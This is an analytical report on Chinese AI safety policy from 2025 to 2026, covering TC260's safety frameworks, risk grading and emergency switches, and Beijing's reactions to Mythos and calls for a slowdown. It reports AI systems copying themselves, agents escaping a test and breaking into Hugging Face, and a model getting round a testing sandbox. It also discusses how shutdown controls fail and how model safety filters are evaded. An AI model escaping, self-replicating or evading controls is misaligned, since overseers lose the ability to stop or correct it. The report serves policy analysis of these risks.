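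Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) identified the plan as the first major national policy document to mention AGI. Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) called its tone on AI "remarkably subdued" for a country with so many of the world's leading models. Leaders who expected AGI soon, whether they welcomed or feared it, would probably have written with more urgency.

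### Why Beijing does both

Analysts have given at least four overlapping explanations for why the leadership warned of AI risks while ordering rapid adoption. The same person may hold more than one.

Sheehan and Singer think China's leaders are really concerned about AI risks but are held back by their economic aims. In their October 2025 article, they write that China hopes to "have its cake and eat it too", using technical standards and model evaluations to limit risks without burdensome regulation. Singer had already called Xi's April remarks his most direct acknowledgment of AI safety concerns so far, and expected regulation to follow soon. The best evidence for this view is that a programme for economic growth repeated the Politburo's call for early warning. But officials routinely copy a leader's phrases, and they gave up nothing by copying this one.

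A second explanation is that the leaders fear the Party losing control more than they fear humanity losing it. Sheehan and Singer hint at this when they mention the fear that AI could escape human, "and therefore the party's", control. They also observe that China has made binding AI rules mainly to control politically sensitive content. That explains well why a chatbot's answers on politics are tested before launch but its knowledge of pathogens is not.

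Fear that AI threatens the Party's power would explain the leadership's warnings better than its push for rapid adoption. In November 2025 the Politburo held a study session on governing the internet. In the introduction to its translation of Xinhua's *At the 23rd Collective Study Session* (2025), CSET concludes that the Party still worried about its hold on online debate, but that Xi seemed to view AI more as a help than a threat. AI Plus supports this reading, since the State Council wants to use AI to identify online information more precisely and to strengthen public security. Leaders who saw AI mainly as a rival to the Party would presumably be slower to introduce it in government offices.

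The third explanation is reputation abroad. Karson Elmgren, Singer and Oliver Guest argue in AI Frontiers that frontier safety comes second to development and growth in China's diplomacy as well as at home. They describe the Action Plan as a competing vision to the Trump administration's AI plan. Toner noted that the whole final paragraph of the Politburo summary was about international engagement and help for poorer countries, a theme she expected to persist as the United States withdrew from international leadership. Davos, Shanghai and the UN were also good places for China to appear responsible. However, reputation is a weaker explanation for the emergency plan and AI Plus, which were instructions to Chinese officials, and for the list of hazards, which puts AI safety last and which few foreigners will read.

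Finally, Chinese leaders may simply believe that they can manage AI. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) summarises this view as AI being "a powerful but governable technology". Johanna Costigan of the Paulson Institute made a similar argument after the April session. She thought officials would accept AGI if it was economically useful and had basic safety mechanisms, and rejected the assumption that the Party would never allow it because it might be uncontrollable. Ding's metaphor of the brake and accelerator reflects the same confidence, as does the safety passage in AI Plus, which treats risk as a set of faults to monitor and repair. This explanation has the advantage of not requiring the leaders to be hiding anything or contradicting themselves. It fits less well with Xi's talk of unprecedented risks and the choice of a lecturer who warned of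 self-improving AI.

Each explanation leads to different expectations about what the government would do next.

| Explanation | What one would expect | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Real concern, held back by growth | Cheap safeguards first, such as standards and tests; costlier ones after a serious danger finding | Serious danger findings bring no new duties for developers |
| Fear for the Party's control | Strict rules on what AI tells the Chinese public; little interest in laboratories or in models that foreigners download | Compulsory tests for weapons knowledge or self-replication |
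| Reputation abroad | New initiatives and organisations, mostly at international events; few duties at home | Costly domestic rules that officials do not advertise abroad |
| Powerful but governable | More monitoring, graded rules and emergency planning; rejection of calls to slow down | The state halts a release or a training run because of either risk |

Statements alone will rarely show which of the four explanations is right. In July 2026 Xi said that AI should "always remain under human control", which is consistent with all four (The Straits Times, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, 2026). Beijing also dismissed some AI warnings as "fearmongering" and saw calls to slow down as an attempt to hold China back, according to Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026). We would expect this response from leaders who think AI is governable,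 but worried leaders who distrust American motives might respond in the same way.

A mixture of the first and last explanations fits 2025 best. The leaders seem to have taken the risks seriously enough to ask for warning systems, and to have been confident enough to order mass adoption before those systems existed. If an open-weight model gave real help with biological weapons, monitoring and emergency response would be of little use once people had downloaded it, so the government would have to stop its release or accept the danger.

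## September 2025: the second safety framework

On 15 September 2025, about three weeks after the State Council published AI Plus, TC260 released the second edition of its AI Safety Governance Framework. Like the first edition, Framework 2.0 is not binding, but it explains more fully how AI might help terrorists obtain weapons, makes preventing loss of control a governing principle, and discusses the dangers of open-weight models. It improves on the first edition's descriptions of these risks more than on its remedies.

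### Who wrote it

The national computer emergency centre, CNCERT/CC, organised the drafting with AI institutions, research institutes and companies, according to China Daily. It worked under the CAC's guidance, and TC260 issued the result as a technical document. Sheehan and Singer point out that Huawei and Alibaba appear in the acknowledgements. Alibaba publishes many open-weight models, so at least one company with a commercial interest in them had some part in a document about their risks.

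In *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management*, an article in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, Lin (2025) credits "the Chinese government" with drafting the framework. The CAC's role makes that defensible, but the description gives a technical document more authority than it has. According to Geopolitechs, the CAC had become cautious about issuing new binding rules after its rules on generative AI, and was using yearly updates of the framework to keep its influence. If this reading is right, the CAC could let experts write frankly about extreme risks because no company would have to change anything in response.

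### What changed

The second framework keeps the overall structure of principles, risks, technical measures and guidelines, and adds detail to each part, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. The table lists the changes that matter most for misuse and loss of control.

| Subject | Framework 1.0 (2024) | Framework 2.0 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of risks | Inherent in the technology; from its use | Adds "derivative" risks to society and the environment |
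| Principles | Prudent innovation, quick adjustment, technical and managerial controls, cooperation | Adds trustworthy application and preventing loss of control |
| Loss-of-control scenario | AI gains resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and seeks power | The same steps, after a sudden "leap" in intelligence |
| Measure against it | Emergency controls in key sectors | Circuit breakers and one-click control for extreme situations |
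| Weapons | AI lowers the skill needed | Adds how AI systems come by the knowledge |
| Weapons data in training | Exclude it | Exclude it |
| Open models | Flaws pass to models built on them | Adds that criminals can train "malicious models" |
| Grading | Proposes grading, without levels | Three factors and five levels |
| Guidelines | Arranged by type of reader | Arranged by stage in a system's life |

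Geopolitechs slightly overstates the difference between the two frameworks when it compares Framework 1.0 to a "declaration" and Framework 2.0 to an "instruction manual". It lists the ability to return to an earlier version of a model as a new measure, but the 2024 text, which SESEC reproduces, already told developers to keep that ability. The 2024 text also included public complaint channels and cooperation through the G20 and BRICS.

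The new guidelines are still easier to use. They contain more than 30 measures for research, deployment, operation and use, such as checking outside tools for vulnerabilities before deployment and keeping logs afterwards. Both measures would help with AI agents, which act through tools and may take many steps before anyone looks at the result.

The derivative risks come from the spread of AI through society. They include falling demand for labour, a weaker ability to learn and create independently, and emotional dependence on human-like products. TC260 also criticised the "disorderly construction of computing infrastructure", as quoted by Jiang, for using up electricity, land and water. This criticism was unusually direct given that the State Council had recently ordered ministries and regions to speed up AI adoption.

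In Jiang's account, the loss-of-control scenario belongs to this group too, which suits it no better than its old place among the ethical risks.

### Preventing loss of control becomes a principle

The Straits Times translates the new principle as "trusted application, preventing loss of control". According to Lin, the framework links the principle to avoiding uncontrollable risks to "human survival and development", a danger that Framework 1.0 did not mention.

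An appendix on trustworthy AI lists human control first. "A human control system should be established at critical stages of AI systems", TC260 wrote, so that people keep the final decision. The strictness of this requirement depends on what counts as a critical stage. A bank might have an employee approve every loan that an AI system recommends, which could catch a bad loan, or it might only have a manager approve the system once, before it goes into use.

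The scenario is mostly the one from 2024, but the drafters added that AI might go through "sudden, beyond-expectation 'leaps' in intelligence" before it acquires resources, copies itself and competes with people for control. The wording that this "cannot be excluded" may not be new. The official English translation of the 2024 document simply called the scenario a risk, but The Straits Times gives much the same phrase for that document.

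Such a leap makes the problem harder because it leaves testers less time to react. If a developer's models improve gradually, its testers may see one version fail to copy itself, the next succeed occasionally and a third succeed often. After a leap, a model might go from failing to succeeding between two rounds of tests, or during training, when nobody is testing it. TC260 did not explain what would cause a leap, though the drafters may have been generalising from their surprise at the new reasoning models.

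A system might also copy itself without any leap. *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, a summer 2025 study from the Shanghai AI Laboratory that Concordia AI summarised, gave agents ordinary reasons to do so. In one setting, the agent faced a surge in demand that a second copy could help it monitor, and in another, its operating resources were shrinking. The study tracked four stages, from the agent recognising that it needed to act to checking that the copy had achieved its purpose. More than half of the 21 models tested showed a tendency towards "uncontrolled self-replication".

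### What the commentators made of it

The CAC published expert commentaries on its website that were more dramatic than the framework itself. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory called the new focus on human control a "major leap" in the logic of governance. He said the framework was meant to protect national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity. Another commentary, probably by Hong Yanqing, a cybersecurity professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, mentioned the possibility of "AI breaking loose". Its wording about threats to human survival closely matches his.

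Hong considered the treatment of extreme risks one of the most important updates. He wrote, in Sheehan and Singer's translation, that it had brought "existential risks" into "policy considerations", and gave AI-made weapons of mass destruction and uncontrollable behaviour as examples.

A Chinese regulator that publishes such arguments evidently finds them acceptable and perhaps wants officials to read them, but publishing them does not make them policy. Sheehan and Singer call these explainers an imperfect guide to future regulation and expect control of political content to remain the main concern among the framework's nearly 30 risks. The wider bureaucracy did not share Wang's and Hong's sense of urgency. Two months later, CAICT still rated loss of control a medium-low priority.

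### Weapons knowledge in training data and search tools

TC260 gave its passage on weapons the heading "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, but the risk it describes is misuse. According to a glossary by Tsinghua CISS, *shikong*, the Chinese word for loss of control, can mean either that a machine stops working as its rules or owners intend or that people lose the ability to manage something. The weapons passage uses the second sense and applies it to knowledge. Governments could lose control of information that they had kept from terrorists for decades, even if the AI system obeyed its user perfectly.

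The framework described two ways an AI system can acquire such knowledge. Developers train models on very broad collections of text, which may include basic knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Some systems also use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents and gives the relevant passages to the model before it answers. TC260 feared that extremists could use such systems to learn about these weapons, and even to design, make and use them, which would undermine existing arms control.

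Sheehan and Singer call this perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that training "inevitably incorporates dual-use knowledge", meaning knowledge with both peaceful and military uses. In the translation Jiang quotes, however, TC260 wrote only that datasets "may include" such knowledge. A developer could read "may" as permission to assume that its own data contains none.

The countermeasures included a call to exclude sensitive data on these weapons from training. Almost the same sentence is in Framework 1.0, although Sheehan and Singer present it as part of the second framework's deeper treatment of catastrophic risk. The drafters had added a source of dangerous knowledge other than training data, but the measure they kept works only on training data.

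Suppose a developer removes every paper on nerve agents from its training data, and a customer then connects the model to a large library of chemistry journals. The model has not memorised how to make a nerve agent, but it can find the relevant papers and help a beginner follow them. To prevent this, the developer or the customer would have to control which papers the model can search, or train it to refuse. Users of an open-weight model can undo the refusal training and connect the model to any library they choose.

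Sensitive data is also difficult to exclude well. Much of the chemistry and biology behind these weapons is useful in medicine and industry, so a broad filter would make a model worse at legitimate work. Some specialised models learn from proteins rather than text, so a rule about sensitive data would have to cover biological sequences as well as written instructions. In a study that Concordia AI also summarised, a team from Peking University and other institutions tested protein models against 429 known toxins and viral proteins. Up to 70 per cent of attempts to get round the models' safety filters succeeded.

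The Chinese government's arms control white paper, published later in 2025, took up only part of this passage. According to Concordia AI, it raised the combination of AI and dual-use chemicals but none of the other ways AI might help with CBRN weapons.

### Open-weight models

Sheehan and Singer call Framework 2.0 the first authoritative Chinese discussion of risks from open-weight models. Until then, the government had mostly supported such models. The drafters wrote that a defect in an open base model can spread to the many products that companies build on it, and worsen as it spreads. They also wrote that open models make it "easier for criminals to train 'malicious models'".

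TC260 had already warned in 2024 that defects could pass from foundation models to the models built on them. It recommended protecting models from tampering while they run and stopping them from leaking personal data, but neither measure would find an inherited defect. The warning about criminals retraining models was new, and it was significant because the committee had recommended open-source release a year earlier.

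In response, TC260 called for stronger "assessment of security flaws propagation from foundation models and open-source models". Sheehan and Singer understandably find this unsatisfying. An assessment might find a flaw before many companies inherit it, but a criminal can deliberately retrain a model to write ransomware even if the model had no flaw when its developer released it.

The drafters could have gone further by recommending that developers retrain their own models on harmful examples before release, to see how quickly the safeguards disappear, and postpone the release if the result is bad. Chinese researchers were also working on models that resist such retraining. A team at South China University of Technology trained models to answer dangerous requests with harmless but irrelevant information, such as how to make coffee when asked how to make a bomb. If an attacker tries to train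 this behaviour away, the model is supposed to lose its general ability to follow instructions. Researchers at Peking University and Tsinghua tried to erase harmful knowledge so thoroughly that retraining could not bring it back. These methods were still experimental, but because the framework only gives advice, the drafters could have recommended that developers try them.

Some influential Chinese lawyers wanted more caution too. That autumn, the lead drafters of two unofficial proposals for an AI law published an article in *Science* with colleagues from industry, including employees of Alibaba and DeepSeek, two of the main publishers of open-weight models. They praised Chinese rules for exempting research and the open release of models, because they thought these exemptions helped innovation. They also acknowledged that misuse of open models could bring "extreme risks" and suggested "a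 more cautious approach" to frontier models, going somewhat further than TC260 had.

### Grading a system

Framework 1.0 had proposed grading AI systems but did not explain how. Framework 2.0 has five levels of risk: low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. TC260 wanted each sector's regulator to choose the level based on a system's intelligence, use and scale.

A company might build an AI agent for waterworks that reads the sensors, orders chemicals and works out how much chlorine the water needs. A water regulator that counts the ability to act alone as part of intelligence might grade the agent like this.

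| Factor | Trial in one town | Use in 300 waterworks |
|---|---|---|
| Level of intelligence | Suggests doses, which an engineer approves | Plans ahead and changes doses itself |
| Nature of application | Drinking water, where errors can poison people | The same |
| Scale | 20,000 people | 40 million people |
| Plausible grade | Considerable | Extremely serious |

The underlying model could be the same in both columns. This is a strength of the method, because it would give a regulator a reason to reassess a harmless trial that grows into something a whole region depends on. But the grades are a matter of judgement, and another regulator might call the trial "moderate" because of the engineer, or "major" because it involves drinking water. Sheehan and Singer find the system "relatively high-level and a bit bureaucratic".

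It works less well for a general-purpose model. A developer about to publish one as a free download can test how capable it is, but does not know who will use it or for what. The number of users is also a poor measure of the risk of misuse, since one group with a biological weapon could kill more people than a million careless users. A model that escaped from a laboratory might have had no outside users, so on scale it would have ranked among the safest systems in the country.

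Grading also requires reliable tests, and TC260 called for China to establish a safety assessment system. Sheehan and Singer note that the science of measuring these risks is immature in China and elsewhere. The framework is only advice, so a company does not have to delay a release even at the highest grade.

### Whether a switch would work

For loss of control, the second framework suggested "circuit breakers and one-click control" in "extreme situations". A household circuit breaker cuts the power automatically when the current passes a limit. An AI version might suspend an agent that suddenly opened hundreds of accounts or sent large files abroad. One-click control lets a person stop the system with a single command.

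These are better than the general emergency measures of 2024, and they could work well for ordinary faults. If the waterworks agent misread a sensor and kept adding chlorine, an automatic limit on the dose would protect the town while an engineer switched the agent off.

The framework's own scenario is much harder to handle. Suppose the agent has become far more capable than its operators realise and starts to rent servers with the company's money. A circuit breaker on spending or network traffic might stop it then, if someone had set the limit in advance and the agent could not change it. Once the agent has a working copy on a rented server, the button at the waterworks stops only the original.

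An agent might also copy itself before anyone can shut it down, as one system did in the Fudan University tests of March 2025. Confinement can also fail. The Straits Times reported that in August 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, got round a testing sandbox at the British AI Security Institute.

Pressing the button can also do harm. If 300 waterworks rely on the agent and have dismissed the staff who used to set the doses, switching it off endangers the water supply. Managers would be tempted to wait for more evidence, which would give an escaping system more time. The more AI Plus succeeds, the more often officials could face this choice. With open-weight models, there is also no way to switch off every copy.

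The proposal is therefore most useful early in an escape and against systems that cannot interfere with their own controls. Operators could rely least on either condition in a sudden leap in intelligence, which the drafters themselves added to the scenario.

On 22 September, a week after the framework, TC260 issued guidelines for AI emergencies, but they don't explain how such a shutdown would work in practice. They cover harmful content, data breaches and attacks on AI systems. Companies may have to suspend a service or retrain a model, and should report serious incidents to the authorities. Concordia AI found no mention of loss of control in the guidelines, which also don't specify who would press the "pause button" that China's ambassador had asked for at the UN in 2023.

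### Foreign or domestic readers

The passages on extreme risks in Framework 2.0 may be little more than diplomacy if TC260 wrote the document mainly for foreigners, but they are more likely to turn into standards if it was written mainly for Chinese officials and companies.

The framework seems to be aimed partly at a foreign audience. TC260 published an official English translation with the Chinese text, as it had in 2024, and tied the framework to Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative. A CNCERT/CC official hoped for cooperation that "transcends borders, sectors, and industries", in Geopolitechs' translation of the announcement. Hong argued that the measures on labelling AI-generated content matched American and European practice, and called the framework a "China solution" to global governance. Lin, writing in English, emphasized sharing the benefits of AI with other countries.

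Sheehan and Singer nevertheless conclude that the framework is mainly domestic. TC260 released it during Cybersecurity Week, an event for a Chinese audience, although the UN General Assembly met the following week. China had prepared a separate initiative for the UN, a rather vague one on international cooperation in applying AI. The framework asks sector regulators to grade risks and tells developers what to do at each stage, which is of little use to a foreign diplomat. The previous edition had also led to Chinese standards within a year. Sheehan and Singer compare the new edition to the voluntary AI risk framework from NIST, the US standards agency, but expect China to turn the Chinese framework's advice into binding requirements much faster.

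They have the better case, and the commentaries support it. Wang's remarks about human survival appeared on the CAC's website, and Sheehan and Singer read Hong's explainer in Chinese. A government that wanted only to impress foreigners would have had little reason to publish such arguments for domestic readers.

Ten days after releasing Framework 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help write a national standard for grading AI risks. This is stronger evidence than the earlier labelling standards, which also served the Party's interest in controlling information. The new standard's working title refers to grading "Artificial Intelligence Application", so it is more likely to apply to something like the waterworks agent than to a new model still in its developer's laboratory.

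## April to September 2026: Beijing's response to Mythos, rogue agents and calls to slow down

TC260's first two frameworks dealt mostly with dangers that might arrive later. Some of those dangers became current between April and August 2026. An American company built a model that could find and exploit software flaws by itself, AI agents escaped from a test and broke into another company's systems, and a Chinese model got round a British test environment. Xi Jinping called for better measures against loss of control that summer, and his state security minister named two American models as signs of a growing threat to Chinese infrastructure. But when the heads of American laboratories proposed slowing down in September, the Foreign Ministry dismissed the idea.

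### The first months after Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April but decided not to release it to the public, according to the World Economic Forum's *Anthropic's Mythos moment*. The company gave the model only to selected organisations, so that they could fix their software before attackers had a similar model. Other organisations, presumably including China's banks and power companies, had to prepare for attacks without it.

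Eight days later Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published a long essay on national security in the Party journal Qiushi. According to Trivium China's *China's spy chief lays out threat landscape* (2026), he listed six threats: foreign-backed subversion, coercion by hegemonic powers, separatism, terrorism, espionage and the technology contest between great powers. AI was not a separate category. Chen had probably finished most of the essay before Anthropic's announcement, so it is poor evidence of what he thought about Mythos.

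In June, CAC head Zhuang Rongwen wrote about combining digital growth with protection against risk. Trivium China saw a stronger emphasis on critical infrastructure in his essay (*CAC chief sharpens the focus on critical-infrastructure security*, 2026). The timing would fit a reaction to Mythos, but the concern about infrastructure was not new. Chen had earlier warned in the CAC's journal of cyber threats to transport, energy, finance and communications, according to Liu's *From AI to data leaks, cyber dangers threaten China's infrastructure*.

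Chinese scholars could write about Mythos more directly. Li Yan (2026), of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a Beijing think tank, described the model's ability to find and exploit flaws on its own in *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives*. Li worried that concentrating so much power in a few technology giants would sharpen the rivalry between states. Li was not announcing policy, but Chen made a similar complaint in September about who owns the best models.

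### Xi's speech in Shanghai

Xi opened the World AI Conference on 17 July. His remark that AI should always remain under human control came at the end of a much longer sentence, which Zhang Hongshi (2026) quotes in full in *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系*. Before that, Xi asked for close attention to AI's "intrinsic and derivative" risks, systems of law, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, a firm safety baseline, and action against misuse and malicious use.

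Most of this was old. Xi had asked the Politburo for monitoring, early warning and emergency response in April 2025, and the promise of human control dates from his Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023. The words "intrinsic and derivative" are more interesting, because the technical committee TC260 had used similar terms to sort risks in Framework 2.0. Xi seems to have taken the terms from the committee, though his speechwriters may have found them elsewhere.

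In another passage, which Xinhua quotes, Xi said that measures to prevent loss of control (*shikong*, the word TC260 had used in its frameworks) needed to be improved promptly. In the same passage he said that regulators had to judge precisely how far to go, warning against regulating too much as well as too little.

He also compared AI to a *qianlima*, a legendary horse that can run a thousand *li* in a day, and said it should run both fast and steadily. In 2023, China's UN ambassador had compared AI to a wild horse that might bolt. Xinhua's reporters explained that making AI trustworthy did not mean shackling it.

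It is less clear what Xi meant by control. The Xinhua reporters explaining why AI should be a "trusted tool" began with biased algorithms, filter bubbles and the abuse of data, and only later mentioned technology that escapes control and harms human welfare. In a text from Fudan University, the same words refer mainly to protecting people's dignity and rights and preventing the use of AI to manipulate society. Zhang Hongshi, who runs a provincial academy of social sciences, came closer to frontier safety in his December article for People's Daily. He listed systems that escape control among the derivative risks, and wanted monitoring, audit records and a human backstop for high-risk systems. An official could therefore cite Xi's sentence to support censorship, consumer protection or tests for self-replication.

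The Straits Times reported that Sun Xiaobo, the senior Foreign Ministry official for AI, told a UN meeting in August that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation. Such a law could eventually give developers legal duties based on Xi's statements.

Xi also said that countries should oppose "overstretching" the idea of national security in AI and placing their own security above that of others. He did not name the United States in that passage, but Xinhua's reporters followed it with a complaint about artificial technology barriers. Two months later, much of the Chinese response to the proposed slowdown stemmed from the same grievance.

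### The break-in at Hugging Face

Also in July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face found tightly restricted American models less useful for its forensic investigation, so it used Z.AI's open-weight model GLM-5.2 instead.

The restrictions probably got in the way because an investigator has to ask many of the questions an attacker would. To reconstruct a break-in, the investigator may need a model to explain what malicious code does and which flaw it exploits. A cautious model may refuse because it cannot distinguish the investigator from an attacker. A security team can run an open-weight model on its own machines, adapt it to the task and keep the stolen or damaged files private.

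Chinese developers had been promoting open-weight models partly on these grounds. The case gave them a very good example, because the intruders came from a leading closed American laboratory and the company they attacked turned to a free Chinese model for help. A Reuters report in The Straits Times attributes this defence of open models to developers, not to the Chinese government.

The argument is sound but incomplete, because GLM-5.2 can also help attackers, as CAISI had found. Whether open models help defenders more than attackers depends partly on how quickly organisations fix a flaw after someone finds it. A specialist technology company may need hours, while a county hospital with old software may need months.

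### Kimi K3

In August, the UK AI Security Institute found that Kimi K3 had got round its test environment. This was a harder case for Beijing than Mythos or the OpenAI agents, because the model was Chinese and anyone could download it.

On 13 August People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, celebrated K3 on its front page. Global Times published the article in English as *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (2026). The article begins its account of China's strength in AI with K3's open release, and calls K3 the largest open-source model in the world, with 2.8 trillion parameters. It does not mention the British test, though the newspaper may have gone to press before the result was public.

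The article does discuss safety. It cites an evaluation by the company Dongbi Tech Data and the Shanghai University of Finance and Economics as an example of how China balances development and security. The evaluation put 313 high-risk science and technology questions to 38 Chinese and foreign models. Such a test can show whether a model gives dangerous answers, but not whether the same model, working as an agent, tries to get out of a test environment.

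People's Daily also quoted, with evident approval, a New York Times commentator who wrote that the United States treats frontier models like nuclear weapons, while China treats them like nuclear energy, a less risky technology to share and sell. The comparison is less favorable to China than the newspaper seems to have thought. Governments license and inspect nuclear power stations, and operators can shut them down, but Moonshot cannot inspect or shut down a copy of K3 on someone else's computer.

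The Reuters article of 14 September covers both the K3 test and China's plans for loss of control, but reports no official Chinese reaction to the test. This is weak evidence that officials did nothing, since a regulator could have spoken to Moonshot privately. The test did not lead to a general pause in Chinese model releases. In the second week of September, DeepSeek released a new flagship model, V4.1-Flash, which narrowly beat K3 on a test of coding and agent tasks, according to Peng (2026), *DeepSeek Ships V4.1-Flash, Enflame Goes Public, and Anthropic's New Accusation*.

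### Chen Yixin's six risks

Chen published his second major essay of the year on 13 September, in the CAC's magazine *China Cyberspace*. In the opening, which Caixin reproduced, he called AI the main battlefield of global technological competition. He then set out eight points of guidance from Xi's statements. One of them makes innovation the "primary driving force" and security the "baseline requirement", as translated in *PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (Cowhig, 2026). He turned to the dangers only after these points.

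The table follows the Chinese text of Chen's passage on risks.

| Risk | Chen's examples | Who or what causes it |
|---|---|---|
| Political security | Deepfakes, AI-written rumours and automated accounts that spread them cheaply | "Hostile forces" and people with ulterior motives |
| Cyberattacks | Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a new stage; automated discovery of flaws | Some countries and organisations |
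| Espionage and leaks | Foreign agencies' data mining; Chinese users who give sensitive data to foreign AI products; insecure agent tools | Foreign spies, careless users, weak software |
| Unequal technological development | Entity lists, technology controls, monopolies over standards, closed-source ecosystems | Countries with a lead in AI |
| Social governance | Opaque algorithms, poisoned data, unclear responsibility for automated decisions | The technology itself, and laws that lag behind it |
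| Warfare | Military AI in the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran | Armed forces with better AI |

Chen put political security first and gave figures to show how exposed China had become. More than 500 million people in the country used AI products by June 2026, and the models processed over 140 trillion tokens (roughly, pieces of words) a day. He feared that an enemy could use the same technology to produce political rumours cheaply and in bulk. This kind of misuse threatens the Party more directly than it threatens anyone's life.

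Chen's warning about cyberattacks is much closer to the risk of mass harm. He thought that hacking had entered a phase of "AI versus AI", in which some countries and organisations can find software flaws in bulk and automatically link them into an attack. For example, a system might use one flaw to enter a power company's email server, steal an engineer's password there and then use a second flaw to reach the controls of the grid. A skilled team can already do this by hand, but Chen said that automation makes it cheaper and lowers the skill required, creating serious risks for China's critical infrastructure.

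He presented the two American models as signs of this change and did not accuse anyone of using them against China (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). Western governments had a similar worry, and in June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that frontier AI could transform cyber operations within months. Reports of software flaws have since reached record levels, but Martin notes that attacks had not yet risen to match.

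Chen's account of the threat left out China's own hacking operations, which Beijing routinely denies. Days earlier, Anthropic had described a Chinese-speaking group that used Claude to look for unknown flaws and found several in a major security product. The company identified two of the group's operators as undergraduates at a university in Hunan. If students in China can misuse an American model in this way, the threat does not come only from foreign governments.

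None of the six risks is an AI system that escapes human control. The closest is Chen's remark on "Lobster", the nickname of an open-source agent tool that became very popular in China in early 2026. He warned that outsiders could take over a user's device through such tools, but he treated the agent as a security weakness that spies could exploit, not as something that might act on its own. He also left out the Hugging Face break-in, although it would have suited a critic of American AI. He may have omitted it because no government or criminal had ordered the attack, and his list was largely about threats from enemies.

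### Fear of AI and fear of an adversary's AI

Chen's essay is mostly about the second of these fears. He presents people outside China, or working against the Party, as a main cause of nearly every risk he names. Only the passage on social governance is mainly about faults in the technology.

He had also published an article in a CAC magazine in September 2025. According to Jiang (2025), in *Security minister warns of growing cyberthreats*, that article called foreign suppression of China's cyber industry the greatest external risk to the country's cybersecurity. His 2026 article still cited this suppression but added specific American products. Since he seems to write for the CAC around September anyway, it is less likely that he wrote the 2026 article to answer the American laboratory heads, who called for a slowdown in the same few days.

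Chen's magazine article does not necessarily reflect the whole government's view, because a security minister's job is to look for enemies. The CAC released Framework 3.0 the next day, and Martin reports that it treats loss of control as a core risk. Xi had mentioned the same danger in July. Different parts of the state therefore seem to fear different things. Chen's article has no more legal force than the framework.

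If the danger is Mythos in American hands, the obvious response is to strengthen China's networks and build an equally good model. If any model with such abilities is dangerous, China also has to test its own developers' models and perhaps keep some of them from being released. GLM-5.2 is only a few months behind an Anthropic model in cyber capabilities, so a Chinese equivalent of Mythos might not be far off, and its developer might want to offer it as a free download.

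Chen did not resolve this problem. He saw Mythos as part of a serious threat, but he also criticised the closed-source ecosystems of leading AI countries. Criminals cannot download Mythos partly because Anthropic refused to publish its weights. Chen could reasonably object that closed models leave China unable to inspect or use tools that might be turned against it, but that objection supports giving trusted defenders access, as Anthropic did on a small scale, rather than publishing the weights.

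### The control system Chen proposed

Chen wanted ministries to coordinate more closely and carry out stronger security reviews, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). He proposed a new supervision platform to monitor AI risks and issue early warnings. He also called for research into AI trends, more work on basic technology such as chips and software, and faster legislation covering the research, development, use and oversight of AI.

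The platform follows from what Xi told the Politburo in 2025. It might work well against attacks on Chinese networks, where many organisations see parts of the same campaign. If a bank in Shenzhen and a railway in Chengdu both reported the same strange traffic, a central office could warn everyone else. It would be less useful against a dangerous model still in training, unless the developer had to report its test results. China Daily's summary mentions neither such a duty nor who would run the platform.

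The proposed legislation could matter more, because a law on research and development could apply to a laboratory before it released a model. But at least in this account, Chen asked for faster lawmaking without specifying what developers should have to do.

Chips are an odd item in a plan for controlling AI risk unless one shares Chen's view that dependence on foreign technology is itself a danger. Chinese chips would reduce that risk, the one Chen described most fully, but they would also help Chinese developers train more powerful models, which may increase the risk of loss of control.

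### "Fearmongering"

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower AI development. OpenAI and xAI supported him, but Washington rejected the idea. China's Foreign Ministry called the essay "fearmongering", according to the Guardian, as cited in *Beijing calls the AI slowdown a Cold War playbook* (Linford, 2026).

The phrase "Cold War" seems to come from Global Times, a nationalist newspaper under People's Daily. The Straits Times reports that Global Times called the proposal a "Cold War" tactic, while Linford's headline attributes the phrase to Beijing. Global Times often defends official policy in stronger language than diplomats use, and its editorials do not commit the government to anything. The ministry's remark is an official position, but it was about one essay and is not a considered policy on how fast AI should advance.

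*Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reported the refusal alongside Chen's essay, which had appeared the day before. The two are consistent if one accepts the Chinese view of the competition. No official set out the whole argument in one place, so it has to be pieced together from statements by Xi, Chen and the ministry.

Chinese suspicion of a slowdown starts from the American lead. The United States has the strongest models and uses export controls and entity lists to limit what Chinese companies can buy, including advanced chips. A slowdown that left these controls in place would keep China from catching up. Amodei's essay gave the Chinese good reason for suspicion, because it also urged Washington to impede China. From Beijing, that can look like a request for China to stop while it is behind and accept further obstacles.

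American officials did little to remove this suspicion. Donald Trump also brushed off the warnings, according to The Straits Times to protect the US lead over China. If he treated a slowdown as a threat to that lead, Chinese leaders could reasonably doubt that Washington would accept one on equal terms.

Chen also called AI an "international public good" that poorer countries should be able to use, and People's Daily claimed over 10 billion downloads of Chinese open-source models. Poorer countries would have no say in a slowdown agreed among a few rich companies. This is a fair objection, but it also serves a government that wants the world to adopt Chinese technology.

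The argument is strong against the particular proposal but weaker against slowing down in general. Amodei's motives do not affect whether a more capable model could help attack a power grid or escape its operators. An agreement could also take a form that suited China better. If only the leading American laboratories slowed down, Chinese companies would have time to catch up, and if both sides accepted the same tests before release, neither would have to trust the other's intentions. In April, Andrew Yao had signed the London statement, which also asked for possible delays, so support for delaying some models was not limited to American executives.

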